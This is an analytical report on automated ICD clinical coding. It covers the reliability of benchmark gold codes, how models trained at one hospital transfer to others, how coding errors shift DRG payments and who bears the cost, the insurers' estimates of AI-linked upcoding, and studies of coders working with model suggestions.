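Case mix can also raise a model's score on another hospital's records. The tumour-coding models that Lenz and colleagues trained on German catalogues were more accurate on another institution's records than on those from Mainz. The team warns against taking this as evidence of better general performance, because the other institution's set was small and covered a narrow range of diagnoses.

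F1 can drop only slightly even when the kind of error a model makes changes a lot. *Automatic multilabel detection of ICD10 codes in Dutch cardiology discharge letters* (2021) reports that F1 for three-character codes fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 in external validation. Specificity, the share of letters without a given condition that the model correctly leaves uncoded, fell from 0.92 to 0.61. The false alarm rate therefore rose from 8% to 39%, which anyone reviewing the model's suggestions would notice.

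### What the Boston codes are worth as an answer key

Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) pointed out in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* that nobody had checked the gold-standard codes in MIMIC-III since the Boston hospital's coders assigned them. They calculated that having two coders each recode all 52,726 admissions would take 115 weeks and cost about $316,000, even at an optimistic five minutes per record. Instead, they used software to compare the diagnoses listed in the summaries with the assigned codes, and estimated that the most common codes were under-coded by up to 35%.

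Other codes have no support in the public release of MIMIC-IV, because it leaves out some of the documents the coders read. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model search the discharge summaries for a passage to justify each of 1.77 million code assignments. The model found none for 20.6% of them. This share is an estimate, because a language model can overlook evidence or accept a weak passage. If it is about right, a model that assigned every supported code and no others would have an F1 of about 0.88 on these records.

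People made the same comparison by hand for *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), a set of MIMIC-III charts with marked evidence that several later studies use as a test. Professional coders coded 302 inpatient charts from scratch and highlighted the words that justified each code. They also coded 52 of the charts for doctors' fees. The coders read the other eligible notes in each chart as well as the discharge summary, and could look at the hospital's original codes after finishing.

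Cheng and colleagues confirmed only 2,370 (45.1%) of the hospital's 5,250 inpatient codes and added 1,044 of their own. The public data had no operation notes for more than 37% of the stays, and procedure codes that depend on such notes made up a third of the unconfirmed codes. They think changes in the coding rules since the hospital coded the stays explain some of the rest. They also coded in ICD-10 and translated the results into ICD-9, which may have added a few mismatches.

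The hospital's codes have a precision of 0.45, a recall of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.55 when scored against MDACE's codes as the gold standard. PLM-ICD reaches an F1 of about 0.60 on MIMIC-III when scored against the hospital's codes. So PLM-ICD, which was trained on the hospital's codes, agrees with them better than a second group of professionals does.

Kim and Ganapathi (2021), in *Read, Attend, and Code*, had encountered this earlier and interpreted it as a success. They paid two certified coders to recode 508 MIMIC-III summaries and measured agreement with the hospital's codes by Jaccard similarity, the number of codes in both lists divided by the number in either. Their model scored 42%, 3.9 times the coders' figure. They wrote that it "reaches past the human-level coding baseline", but added that they were not claiming superhuman accuracy.

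The coders worked under difficult conditions. They had to pick from 4,075 codes on a web page and spent about seven minutes or less on each summary, although by the paper's estimate a coder needs 24 minutes for an inpatient chart. They also didn't know the Boston hospital's habits, which the model had learned from tens of thousands of examples. The experiment measures how closely the model imitates one hospital's coders, but it can't establish whether the model or the coders in the experiment chose the right codes.

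Two of MDACE's coders separately coded three inpatient charts, and their agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.97 after they discussed their differences. Some of the differences were only in where they had highlighted the same fact. Others were over symptoms and external causes of injury, which some coders leave out because they are not essential for billing.

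### PLM-ICD away from the Boston hospital

PLM-ICD's scores look stable within MIMIC. In the benchmark results that Liu and Nguyen reprint, its micro-F1 is 0.596 on MIMIC-III, 0.626 on the ICD-9 part of MIMIC-IV and 0.585 on the ICD-10 part. The records span 2001 to 2018 and use two editions of the codes, but they all come from one institution, and the benchmark researchers retrained the model for each set. Motzfeldt and colleagues attribute PLM-ICD's lead on frequent codes mainly to training on data from the same intensive care unit as the test charts.

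In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) tested the MIMIC-IV-trained version of PLM-ICD on four sets of outpatient notes. Its F1, averaged per note, fell from 0.501 on MIMIC-IV to between 0.114 and 0.296 on the outpatient notes.

PLM-ICD scores poorly on outpatient notes mostly because it assigns too many codes. Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 0.652 and a precision of 0.125, so it found about two thirds of the right codes but added seven wrong codes for every right one. Its training data included some of these outpatient notes, but far more records from Boston, where a hospital stay has 14.5 codes on average. The outpatient visits average 2.3.

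A model trained on whole charts seems to learn how many codes one hospital assigns as well as what the codes mean. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 120,000 complete documents, nearly all from Boston, and it scored 0.479 on the outpatient notes and 0.470 on MDACE. They trained another copy on 200,000 short passages, each paired with its code, and only 248 complete documents. That copy scored 0.673 on the outpatient notes and 0.572 on MDACE. The outpatient result is not a clean external test, because 67 of the 248 documents came from the same outpatient collection.

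### Two teams, one set of notes

The two hospitals in Taiwan had different patients, documents and coders, so their scores can't be used to isolate the effect of the coders. Shing's team at Amazon could isolate it because two groups had independently coded the same 110 notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection made for testing AI note-taking. On average, 73% of the codes that either group assigned to a note were assigned by both (Jaccard similarity).

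Two other clinical coders then audited every code. They judged 202 of the first group's 225 codes defensible and 197 of the second group's 228. Removing the indefensible codes raised agreement between the groups only to 77%. For one patient, the groups had no code in common, yet an auditor accepted all four codes. One group coded the constipation as K59.09 and the other as K59.00, which is less specific. One group also added an administrative code about vaccination, and the other added a code for the patient's quadriplegia.

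Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to coding style, meaning a coder's or hospital's consistent habits about what to code and how much documentation to require. This goes slightly beyond what the audit shows, because the auditors judged the codes each group had assigned but not the ones it had left out. If one group overlooked a condition that the rules require coders to record, the other group's code would pass the audit and the oversight would count as style.

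### Describing a hospital's habits in the prompt

If style is systematic, a model should code better when someone tells it which style to follow. Shing and colleagues write the task as

p(code | note, ψ)

which is the probability of a code given the note and a style ψ. The guidelines determine which codes are allowed, and ψ determines which of those a particular coder would choose. To estimate ψ, a language model reads up to 150 coded notes from one source and rates the coding from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions, six for diagnoses and four for CPT codes. The averages describe that source. The table shows the six diagnosis dimensions for two of the five sources.

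| Dimension | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Clinic notes, several hospitals | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem scope | Main complaint only | Every documented problem | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Inference | Only conditions named in the note | Conditions inferred from tests, drugs or context | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Administrative codes | No Z-codes | All Z-codes that apply | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Specificity | Always the unspecified code | The most specific code that can be inferred | 2.9 | 3.3 |
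| Active management | Only if treatment changed | Any documented condition | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Other conditions | Only the focal condition | Every one mentioned | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A program turns the scores into written instructions and adds them to the prompt. For example, an instruction might be to code the main complaint and any problem the doctor dealt with that day. The model, Claude Opus 4.8, needs no training. For comparison, the team also tried a carefully improved prompt with no description of style, and an extreme style with every score set to 1. The table gives F1 for diagnosis codes, averaged per note.

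| Records | PLM-ICD | Opus, short prompt | Opus, improved prompt | Opus, short prompt and matched style | Opus, short prompt and all scores at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of clinic conversations | 0.283 | 0.445 | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.352 |
| Clinic notes, several hospitals | 0.114 | 0.288 | 0.385 | 0.552 | 0.511 |
| ACI-Bench, first group's codes | 0.296 | 0.477 | 0.609 | 0.696 | 0.507 |
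| ACI-Bench, second group's codes | 0.294 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.659 | 0.544 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.501 | 0.488 | 0.455 | 0.461 | 0.107 |

Describing the style helped on all four outpatient sets, most on the clinic notes from several hospitals, where F1 rose from 0.288 to 0.552. It also made the choice of prompting method less important. Averaged over all five sets, the four methods scored between 0.39 and 0.49 without a style description and between 0.52 and 0.56 with one.

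Most of the largest gain came from listing fewer codes. Telling the model to code as little as possible, without giving it any information about these hospitals, raised the score on their notes to 0.511. The gold codes in this set also come from mixed sources, possibly including AI tools, so some of the coding patterns the model matched may be those of another program.

On the conversation summaries, the improved prompt achieved nearly all of the benefit without describing style. The ACI-Bench results are better evidence for matching style, since the matched style beat both the improved and minimal prompts. But the two ACI-Bench groups have almost identical style profiles, so the ten dimensions can't explain why the results differed between them.

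Matching the style helped much less with CPT codes. It raised F1 from 0.602 to 0.656 on the conversation summaries and slightly lowered it on the clinic notes.

Describing the coders' habits to the model also didn't help on MIMIC-IV, where F1 for diagnoses fell from 0.488 to 0.461. Shing and colleagues suspect the problem is the scale they used to describe coders, which they designed for outpatient visits with two or three codes. The coders at the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV are already near the top of that scale, so it leaves little room to describe them further. The missing documents could also explain the result. If a fifth of the codes are based on notes the model isn't given, describing the coders' habits won't help it find those codes.

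### Local convention or local upcoding

Some of the errors that lower F1 are therefore differences in coding convention. Zhang and colleagues describe a woman who sprained her wrist when she hit a pole while playing tennis. Their model coded the sprain, the collision and the sport. The gold list has only the sprain, so the other two codes counted as errors, although the note supports both. Those codes would be useful to a hospital that collects injury statistics but a nuisance to one that leaves them out.

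But a hospital's coding habits can also violate the guidelines. The inference dimension measures something close to upcoding, which means assigning codes that bring a higher payment than the record supports. Suppose a hospital's coders record an acute kidney injury whenever a blood test shows high creatinine, even if no doctor has mentioned the kidneys. The guidelines forbid coding from an abnormal result alone, but the extra code could still move a simple pneumonia from DRG 195 to the better-paid DRG 194. This hospital's style profile would show a high inference score, and a model told to match the profile would add the same code. The model's F1 would rise because the gold codes contain the same violation.

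One of the CPT dimensions carries the same risk, since it runs from the lowest defensible level for a visit to the highest supportable one. Shing and colleagues say that their method measures such preferences without endorsing them, and that some, such as coding a diagnosis the doctor called only probable, approach the limit of what is allowed. They also cite Geruso and Layton's finding that members of private Medicare plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have under traditional Medicare. Private plans earn more when their members have more diagnoses on record. This suggests that payment shapes coding habits, though it doesn't prove that any particular code is false.

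A high score for inference doesn't prove upcoding either. MIMIC-IV scores 3.5, but the Boston coders had the full chart. A diagnosis they seem to have inferred from the discharge summary may be stated explicitly in a note that is not in the public data.

Fine-tuning on a hospital's old bills carries the same risk, but the hospital's coding habits are harder to see because they are stored across billions of parameters. If the habits were written into a prompt, a compliance officer could read them, delete the instruction to infer diagnoses, and keep the one about Z-codes.

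### What a hospital can take from a published score

A published comparison of models is most useful to a hospital whose records resemble the test set. The four larger language models scored highest in both Kaohsiung and Taitung, so a third Taiwanese hospital using the same template would have good reason to start with one of them. The order of those four means little, because their scores in Taitung spanned only 0.015. Large differences between models can appear or disappear when the kind of care changes. PLM-ICD and Opus 4.8 scored nearly the same on Boston hospital stays, but on outpatient notes Opus scored at least 0.16 higher with the same short prompt.

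A model's score on one set of records is a poor predictor of how many codes it will get right at another hospital. F1 on MIMIC understates a model's coding skill, because some of the gold codes have no support in the text and some codes that the text does support are missing. If the model was trained on MIMIC, the score also overstates how well it will do at other hospitals, because the model has learned the habits of the coders who assigned the gold codes. No study has measured both effects for the same model, so a hospital can't adjust the published score to predict its own results.

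Scoring the model against a hospital's own past codes removes the mismatch in coding habits, but the score still measures agreement with the hospital's coders. In the ACI-Bench audit, more than one in ten professionally assigned codes were indefensible. When the model's codes differ from those in the hospital's records, someone has to read the chart to find out which are wrong.

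## What does a coding error cost, and who bears it?

A wrong code can cost an insurer thousands of dollars or nothing, and F1 weights both errors equally. The cost depends mainly on whether the code moves the stay into another DRG. If the new DRG pays better, the hospital that chose the model is paid more at others' expense. Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers link nearly a billion dollars of added spending between 2023 and 2025 to hospitals' AI coding tools. Their data show that hospitals recorded more complications than before, but are much weaker evidence that AI caused the increase.

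### Two wrong codes with the same F1

A hypothetical patient has cancer, and a surgeon removes part of her colon. CMS assigns such operations to DRGs 329 to 331. AAPC, an American association of medical coders, lists them in *Diseases & Disorders of the Digestive System DRG Code Range 326-399*, with the same three levels used for pneumonia: major complications (329), ordinary complications (330) and no complications (331).

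The right diagnosis codes for this patient are C18.6 for the cancer, I10 for high blood pressure, E78.5 for high cholesterol and Z87.891 for past smoking. None of the three secondary codes counts as a complication or comorbidity, so the stay belongs in DRG 331. Her haemoglobin fell after the operation, but no doctor diagnosed anaemia or treated her for it.

Models A and B both find all four codes, and each adds one wrong code. Model A adds D62, anaemia from acute blood loss, and Model B adds K21.9, for acid reflux that she last had ten years ago. Each model has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. But D62 counts as an ordinary complication, so Model A's list puts the stay in DRG 330, while K21.9 doesn't affect the DRG.

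The error in a Medicare payment, before local adjustments, is

error = base rate × (weight of the DRG billed − weight of the right DRG)

CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) provides the current weights for download. At the base rate of about $7,389 given earlier, each 0.1 of weight is worth about $739. Suppose DRG 330 had a weight of 2.5 and DRG 331 a weight of 1.7 (illustrative figures, not the official weights). Model A's extra code would add 0.8 × $7,389, or about $5,911, to the bill, and Model B's would add nothing.

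The same wrong code can also change the payment for one stay but not another. If the patient had a urinary infection that already counted as an ordinary complication, her stay would be in DRG 330 with or without D62. A hospital therefore has to work out the cost of errors for each stay, by running the grouper on both the model's codes and the correct ones and comparing the results.

Omissions work the other way. If the patient really had the anaemia and the model missed it, the hospital would lose the $5,911.

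### Who pays for which error

The insurer pays first when a bill is too high. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, told CNBC that such expenses can eventually raise consumers' premiums and out-of-pocket costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). In Medicare, taxpayers and beneficiaries pay.

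The hospital bears the cost of a missed complication and of a claim that an insurer refuses or reduces. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and coding, the American Hospital Association objects to "downcoding" programs, in which insurers use automated rules to cut payments without reading the medical record. Hospitals then have to appeal, and the association says insurers often reverse their decisions. A hospital can lose money this way even when it coded correctly, because a rule applied without checking the record can't distinguish justified codes from unjustified ones.

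A coding error can also harm the patient, even when it doesn't affect payment. Model B's reflux code costs the insurer nothing, but it leaves a disease in her record that she no longer has. A false entry for kidney failure could be more serious, since a doctor who relied on it might avoid a useful drug or order unnecessary tests. Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, which sells automation software for healthcare administration, raised this problem in the CNBC report. She opposes fully autonomous coding and worries that people will trust AI-generated diagnoses too much once those diagnoses are in the record.

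Distorted statistics mislead researchers and health agencies. If hospitals start recording mild anaemia that they used to ignore, the figures show more anaemia even though patients' health hasn't changed.

Wrong diagnoses also distort risk scores, which predict the cost of a person's care. Medicare pays private plans more for members with higher scores, so here the insurer can gain from an extra code. HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, audited Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama for 2018 and 2019. In 247 of 271 sampled cases, each covering one member for one year, the medical records did not support the diagnosis codes. The overpayments in the sample came to $769,195, from which the auditors estimated a total of at least $7 million. The auditors chose diagnoses especially likely to be miscoded, so the 91% error rate does not apply to the insurer's codes in general.

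### Why the hospital may gain from a worse model

A hospital that judges a coding tool by the income it brings would count Model A's false anaemia code as a success. Vendors encourage hospitals to judge tools this way. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes one company that advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent on its coding software, starting on the first day. Another company sells an ambient scribe, a program that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note, and claims that it brings hospitals an extra $13,000 per clinician per year. Neither figure shows how much of the money comes from wrong codes, and some of it may come from real conditions that coders used to miss.

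The hospital has a direct reason to look for missing codes, but it may learn about excess codes only when an outsider checks. If an insurer audits one in twenty stays with excess codes and takes back only the overpayment, the hospital keeps 95% of the extra money on average. Penalties and liability for false claims make it less attractive to leave excess codes uncorrected.

A hospital can upcode without anyone intending it. If managers ask coders to review only the stays in which the model found no complication, because those seem most likely to have lost income, the coders will add some codes the model missed but never see the ones it assigned wrongly. The hospital's bills will then be too high overall, even though each correction is valid.

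Insurers have the opposite incentive when they process claims, because they save money if their software rejects a valid code. The American Hospital Association accuses them of wanting members to look sick when Medicare calculates risk scores and healthy when a hospital sends a bill. It cites a 2025 report in which MedPAC, Medicare's advisory commission, said upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

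### The insurers' estimate

Bot Mutiny reports on the latest analysis from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, published in September 2026. Using de-identified claims from its member companies, the association estimated that a sharp rise in patients recorded as having complex conditions added $942 million to the companies' spending between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of this, roughly $650 million, came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying groups.

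The association included anaemia after major bowel surgery, the error in the example above, among the diagnoses it studied. Chalker said that hospitals were recording significantly more anaemia without a corresponding increase in transfusions. The association also pointed out that such a diagnosis can come from a single laboratory value, which makes it easy for software to find. Because the guidelines forbid coding from an abnormal value alone, a tool that finds one should prompt a question to the doctor before anyone adds a code.

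The association said the September analysis builds on its earlier research. The March 2026 paper by Wennberg and colleagues describes how the association's data partner, Blue Health Intelligence, made an earlier estimate. The team used hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and kept only DRGs with more than one severity level. It called a stay complex if its DRG required an ordinary or major complication or comorbidity. It then compared actual spending in the last year with what the insurers would have spent if the share of complex stays had stayed at its first-year level.

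For example, suppose a complex stay costs $20,000 and a simple one $14,000, and the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50% to 55%. The insurers pay $17.3 million, but would have paid $17.0 million with the old share. The $300,000 difference is the method's estimate of the cost of increased coding complexity. Both totals use the same prices, so the estimate excludes ordinary price rises.

The method's weakness is that it counts every additional complex stay, including those of patients who really were sicker. To argue that coding was responsible, the paper needs separate evidence that care didn't change.

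In a group of Blue Cross plans with about 62 million members, hospital costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024. The team attributes about a fifth of that rise, or 1.8 percentage points, to coding. A Blue Cross Blue Shield Association release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, gives national estimates of $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. These figures cover different periods and types of care from the September estimate of $942 million, so they can't be added to it.

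### More anaemia, few more transfusions

The table shows the main changes that Wennberg and colleagues found. The first two rows group hospitals by the growth in complex stays of all kinds. The other rows cover maternity stays and group hospitals by whether the share of those stays with code D62 grew by more than 30%.

| Measure | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex stays, tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
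| Complex stays, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Anaemia code, high-growth maternity hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, high-growth maternity hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia code, other maternity hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other maternity hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues conclude that the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals drove much of the increase in complex coding. If those hospitals are similar in size to the rest, they account for only about a quarter of the increase. Selecting the fastest-growing hospitals also guarantees a striking contrast, because some hospitals would grow faster than others in any period.

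The maternity figures are more persuasive. The paper calls the transfusion rate in the high-growth hospitals "relatively flat", although it rose by half, from 0.8% to 1.2%. Even so, these hospitals added about 21 anaemia codes for every additional transfusion. They started with about half the anaemia rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases. Catching up could explain a rise from 4% to about 8%, but it explains a rise to 12.3% less convincingly.

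A lack of transfusions doesn't prove that a particular code is wrong. The guidelines also allow coding of conditions that doctors only evaluated or monitored, and RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that private insurers must follow the same rule. A new mother who receives iron and a second blood test could qualify, though the claim would show no transfusion.

Someone has to read patients' charts to find out whether they had the condition. One Blue Cross plan reviewed charts at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. With help from an obstetrician, the plan found that fewer than 20% of the cases it reviewed met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the paper's strongest evidence that many of the codes were unjustified, but it comes from an insurer's audit of one extreme hospital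 system, and the paper doesn't give the number of charts reviewed.

If the same proportion held for all coded cases in 2024, up to 4.7% of maternity stays would have had real anaemia. That is more than the 2.9% coded in 2022, so the hospitals could have corrected some past omissions while adding far more false diagnoses.

We also can't tell from the audit whether the coding software made the mistakes. The guidelines allow a coder to rely on a doctor's statement that a patient has a condition, even if another doctor would disagree with the diagnosis. If a scribe put anaemia in the note and the doctor signed it, a coding model that returned D62 would have coded the note correctly, but the bill would still be too high.

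The paper puts the cost of the extra anaemia codes in maternity care at $22 million over the whole study. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same amount for a single year.

### What hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association said that the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess how AI tools affect quality, access or spending. In a fact sheet published a month earlier, the association gave other reasons for the rise in coded severity: patients are older and have more chronic illness, simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and coding guidelines have changed.

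These explanations fit a slow rise across many hospitals better than a sudden one in a few. Ageing can't easily explain why the anaemia code tripled at some maternity hospitals in three years and hardly changed at others. A change in national guidelines should have affected both groups of hospitals.

The association's main statistic to show that patients are sicker is the case-mix index, a common gauge of how ill a hospital's patients are, which rose about 5% from 2019 to 2024. But CMS calculates this index from the DRGs that hospitals bill, so it rises when hospitals add more complications to their claims, even if their patients are no sicker.

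Companies that make the tools say they are correcting years of under-documentation, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. They blame the billing system for the higher costs. A provider expert quoted by HFMA (2026) similarly attributed the March figures to more accurate documentation.

Older records offer some support for this claim. Long before the present tools, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson estimated that the most common codes in MIMIC-III were under-coded by up to 35%. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, but that others raise the payment without affecting the patient's care.

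Even a correct code can temporarily lead to overpayment. If hospitals start recording mild complications they used to leave out, patients who cost less to treat move into a higher-paying group whose payment weight is still based on the sicker patients who used to fill it. CMS updates the weights every year, according to a *Q&A* from ACDIS, an association of hospital documentation specialists, so the overpayment should shrink as newer claims enter the calculation. Private insurers' contracts may take longer to adjust.

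### Can claims show that AI is the cause?

Claims can show that coding changed and, for a few conditions, that treatment didn't change with it, but they don't record whether a person or a program suggested a code. The March paper connects the increase to AI mainly through timing. It cites a survey from late 2024 in which 60% of 43 non-profit hospital respondents were testing or using ambient scribes and 45% autonomous coding. It groups hospitals by how fast their coding changed and doesn't compare hospitals that had bought a tool with those that hadn't.

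Timing is weak evidence that these tools raised coded severity, which was already rising before they spread. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study of payments from 2012 to 2016 that found more DRGs with complications and higher payments without a matching increase in disease severity. Federal inspectors found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. The March method holds the share of complex stays at its 2022–2023 level, so it counts any continuation of that older trend as part of the new increase.

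The association's staff are more cautious than some headlines. Chalker told CNBC that several factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why one hospital would differ from another that treats similar patients. According to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, she acknowledged that correct coding might explain some of the difference but thought upcoding with the help of technology more likely.

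In June 2026 the consulting firm PwC forecast that medical costs in the employer market would rise by 9% in 2027, and named providers' use of AI software and scribes among the largest drivers, as Axios reports in *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). PwC attributed the effect of these tools more to changes in coded severity, the mix of cases and the amount paid per claim than to patients using more services. Labour and supplies still account for more of the overall increase, according to Fortune (2026). PwC's forecast is an outside opinion and doesn't isolate the tools' effect on costs.

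A better study would record when each hospital began using a tool, then compare the change in its codes with the change over the same period at similar hospitals without one. Ageing patients and new national guidelines would affect both groups, so much of their influence would cancel out. The study would also have to record scribes and coding models separately, because replacing a coding model won't fix errors that begin in the notes.

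Reviewers would then need to read a random sample of charts without knowing which hospitals used the tools. They could distinguish three things that can all appear on a claim as the same code, D62: false diagnoses, real conditions that didn't affect the stay, and conditions that coders should have recorded all along.

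## Do human coders catch the model's errors?

In four studies from Taiwan, Scandinavia and mainland China, coders who saw a model's suggestions worked faster, coded more accurately, or both. None of the studies reports how many of the model's wrong codes the coders accepted. In a separate experiment, clinicians who were treating patients, not coding, made worse decisions when the suggestions were wrong.

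### How accurate are coders on their own?

Human coders make many mistakes too. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 Swedish report that found 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong. It also cites a Norwegian audit of selected records from 2017, in which up to 40% of the main diagnoses for lung diseases were wrong. In Scandinavia, junior doctors commonly do the coding and medical secretaries check it, so error rates may be lower in countries with trained professional coders.

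Professional coders also vary widely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, had eight coders at a Taiwanese hospital code discharge notes from February 2021 without help, and compared their codes with those of the most experienced coder. The coders' average F1 scores ranged from 0.652 to 0.980, with a median of 0.832. A model with an F1 score of 0.81 on the same notes would have scored higher than three of them.

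One person's codes served as the answer key, so some of those differences may be matters of style, as with the two groups that coded the ACI-Bench notes. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes a more careful answer key, used in a Chinese pilot of ICD-11, the next edition of the international classification. Coders from 58 hospitals took an exam for which two coders had to agree on each answer in the key, and a third settled their disputes. Some questions had more than one acceptable answer.

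### Thirteen weeks in Kaohsiung

The largest of the four studies is the randomised trial that Dai and colleagues ran at the Kaohsiung hospital between October and December 2024. Eleven certified coders enrolled, but one who was close to retirement refused to use the AI-assisted screen and withdrew. The other ten averaged 12 years' experience.

Each week, a rotation schedule assigned every coder to work either manually or with suggestions from one of three models: HAN, PubMedGPT-2 or BioMistral. The coders knew whether they were getting suggestions but not which model produced them. Software recorded the time from opening the coding screen to pressing save. The team collected 12,455 summaries, kept 10,688 after quality checks, and left out the fastest and slowest 2.5% when comparing times.

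Coders were faster on average with each of the three models than without one. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and HAN. The differences were statistically significant, but with this many summaries even a small saving would be significant. The analysis also treated every coding session as independent, although the same ten people did them all, so the results look more certain than they are.

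The time savings did not correspond to the models' accuracy. The table converts each model's precision and recall on the trial's records into numbers of codes per 100 codes the coders finally saved.

| Model | Codes suggested | Suggestions that matched the coders' codes | Suggestions that did not match | Coders' codes the model missed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 50 | 17 | 33 | 83 | Least |
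| PubMedGPT-2 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 58 | Most |
| BioMistral | 93 | 73 | 20 | 27 | Second most |

PubMedGPT-2's shorter list may have been quicker to check than BioMistral's, but it left coders twice as many codes to find on their own. If they found them all, it is surprising that they finished sooner than with BioMistral. HAN's result is even harder to explain, because the coders judged two thirds of its suggestions wrong and it missed five out of six codes. Some of the time saved with HAN probably came from something other than its suggestions.

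One possible explanation is timing, because manual coding was concentrated at the start of the trial and assisted coding at the end. Coders used AI assistance for 37% of summaries in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. The share would have stayed near 75% if each coder had spent one week in four without suggestions. A lighter workload or a change of staff in December would therefore look like an effect of the models. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not adjust for the week. They also had to end the trial early because Taiwan was moving to a new version of ICD-10-CM, and this left the rotation slightly unbalanced.

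The coders had been using the same screen for manual entry since February 2023, so learning a new interface can't explain much of the difference.

### Were the final codes right?

Dai and colleagues write that the coders maintained their accuracy, but the article describes no independent check of the codes they saved. The trial's two research questions were about time and satisfaction. Dai and colleagues explain in the preprint that the models were scored against the coders' own codes, so the models' scores on these records can't show whether the coders were accurate.

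If the coders had accepted HAN's lists without checking them, HAN would have matched far more than 17% of the final codes, so they evidently rejected many of its suggestions or added many codes of their own. But HAN's errors may have been easy to notice. BioMistral's errors were sometimes closer to the right answer, such as a code from the right family but for the wrong part of the body, and a coder in a hurry could more easily miss them.

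The coders' opinions of the models followed the models' accuracy more closely than the coders' speed did. Of the 1,947 ratings, BioMistral received the largest share of positive ratings and HAN the smallest, even though HAN's screen could highlight the words behind its predictions. Coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than senior coders. Dai and colleagues suggest that experienced coders may use the suggestions to verify their own work, while junior coders may be unsure how to judge them. There were only ten coders, so one or two people could account for this difference.

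A trial of this size can show that coders will use a tool in their ordinary work, but not how much time other hospitals would save, especially since the results don't include the one person who disliked the tool enough to leave. To find out whether suggestions changed coding quality, other coders would have to recode a sample of the records without knowing which had been coded with a model's help.

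### Three smaller tests that measured accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of eight coders, who first coded ten cases each without help and then five different cases with the model's predictions. Median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, while the median time hardly changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds.

The model probably coded less accurately than the people it helped. It scored 0.715 on records from the hospital where it was trained, and the coders worked at a different hospital. A less accurate model can still help if it suggests codes that people overlook. The system lists its 20 most likely codes, and in tests on records from the training hospital, those 20 included 87% of the correct ones.

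Two of the eight coders did worse with the model, one falling from 0.980 to 0.951 and the other from 0.848 to 0.827. They may have followed wrong suggestions, but five cases per person are too few to distinguish that from chance. The coders who improved may also have benefited from practice or easier cases, since the assisted round always came second.

Chomutare and colleagues tested Easy-ICD, a tool that suggests five to seven codes for each discharge summary. Fifteen people from Norway and Sweden coded Swedish summaries from gastrointestinal departments, first ten longer ones, averaging 307 words, and then ten shorter ones, averaging 166. One group had the tool only for the long summaries and the other only for the short ones.

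| Summaries | Median time without the tool | Median time with the tool | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Short | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues found a statistically significant time saving only for the long summaries, of 123 seconds, or 46%. They conclude that such tools help most with long text.

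The make-up of the groups is another possible explanation. Six of the nine people who coded the long summaries without the tool were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who had it. The summaries were in Swedish, which Norwegians can usually read, but perhaps more slowly. The mostly Norwegian group was also slower on the short summaries, when it had the tool. A difference in reading speed could therefore have exaggerated the time saved on long summaries and hidden a saving on short ones.

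The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain, and about a third of the codes were still wrong when participants used the tool. The study's software logged whether participants accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, but the article doesn't report the results. Comparing those logs with the answer key would show how often participants accepted a wrong code.

The third test, in *MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared coders with different levels of experience. Two novices with less than two years in the job and two intermediate coders with two to five years coded 100 Chinese records with MKE-Coder, with an older model called MSMN, and without help. They waited three weeks between rounds to reduce the effect of memory. Two coders with more than five years' experience supplied the right answers.

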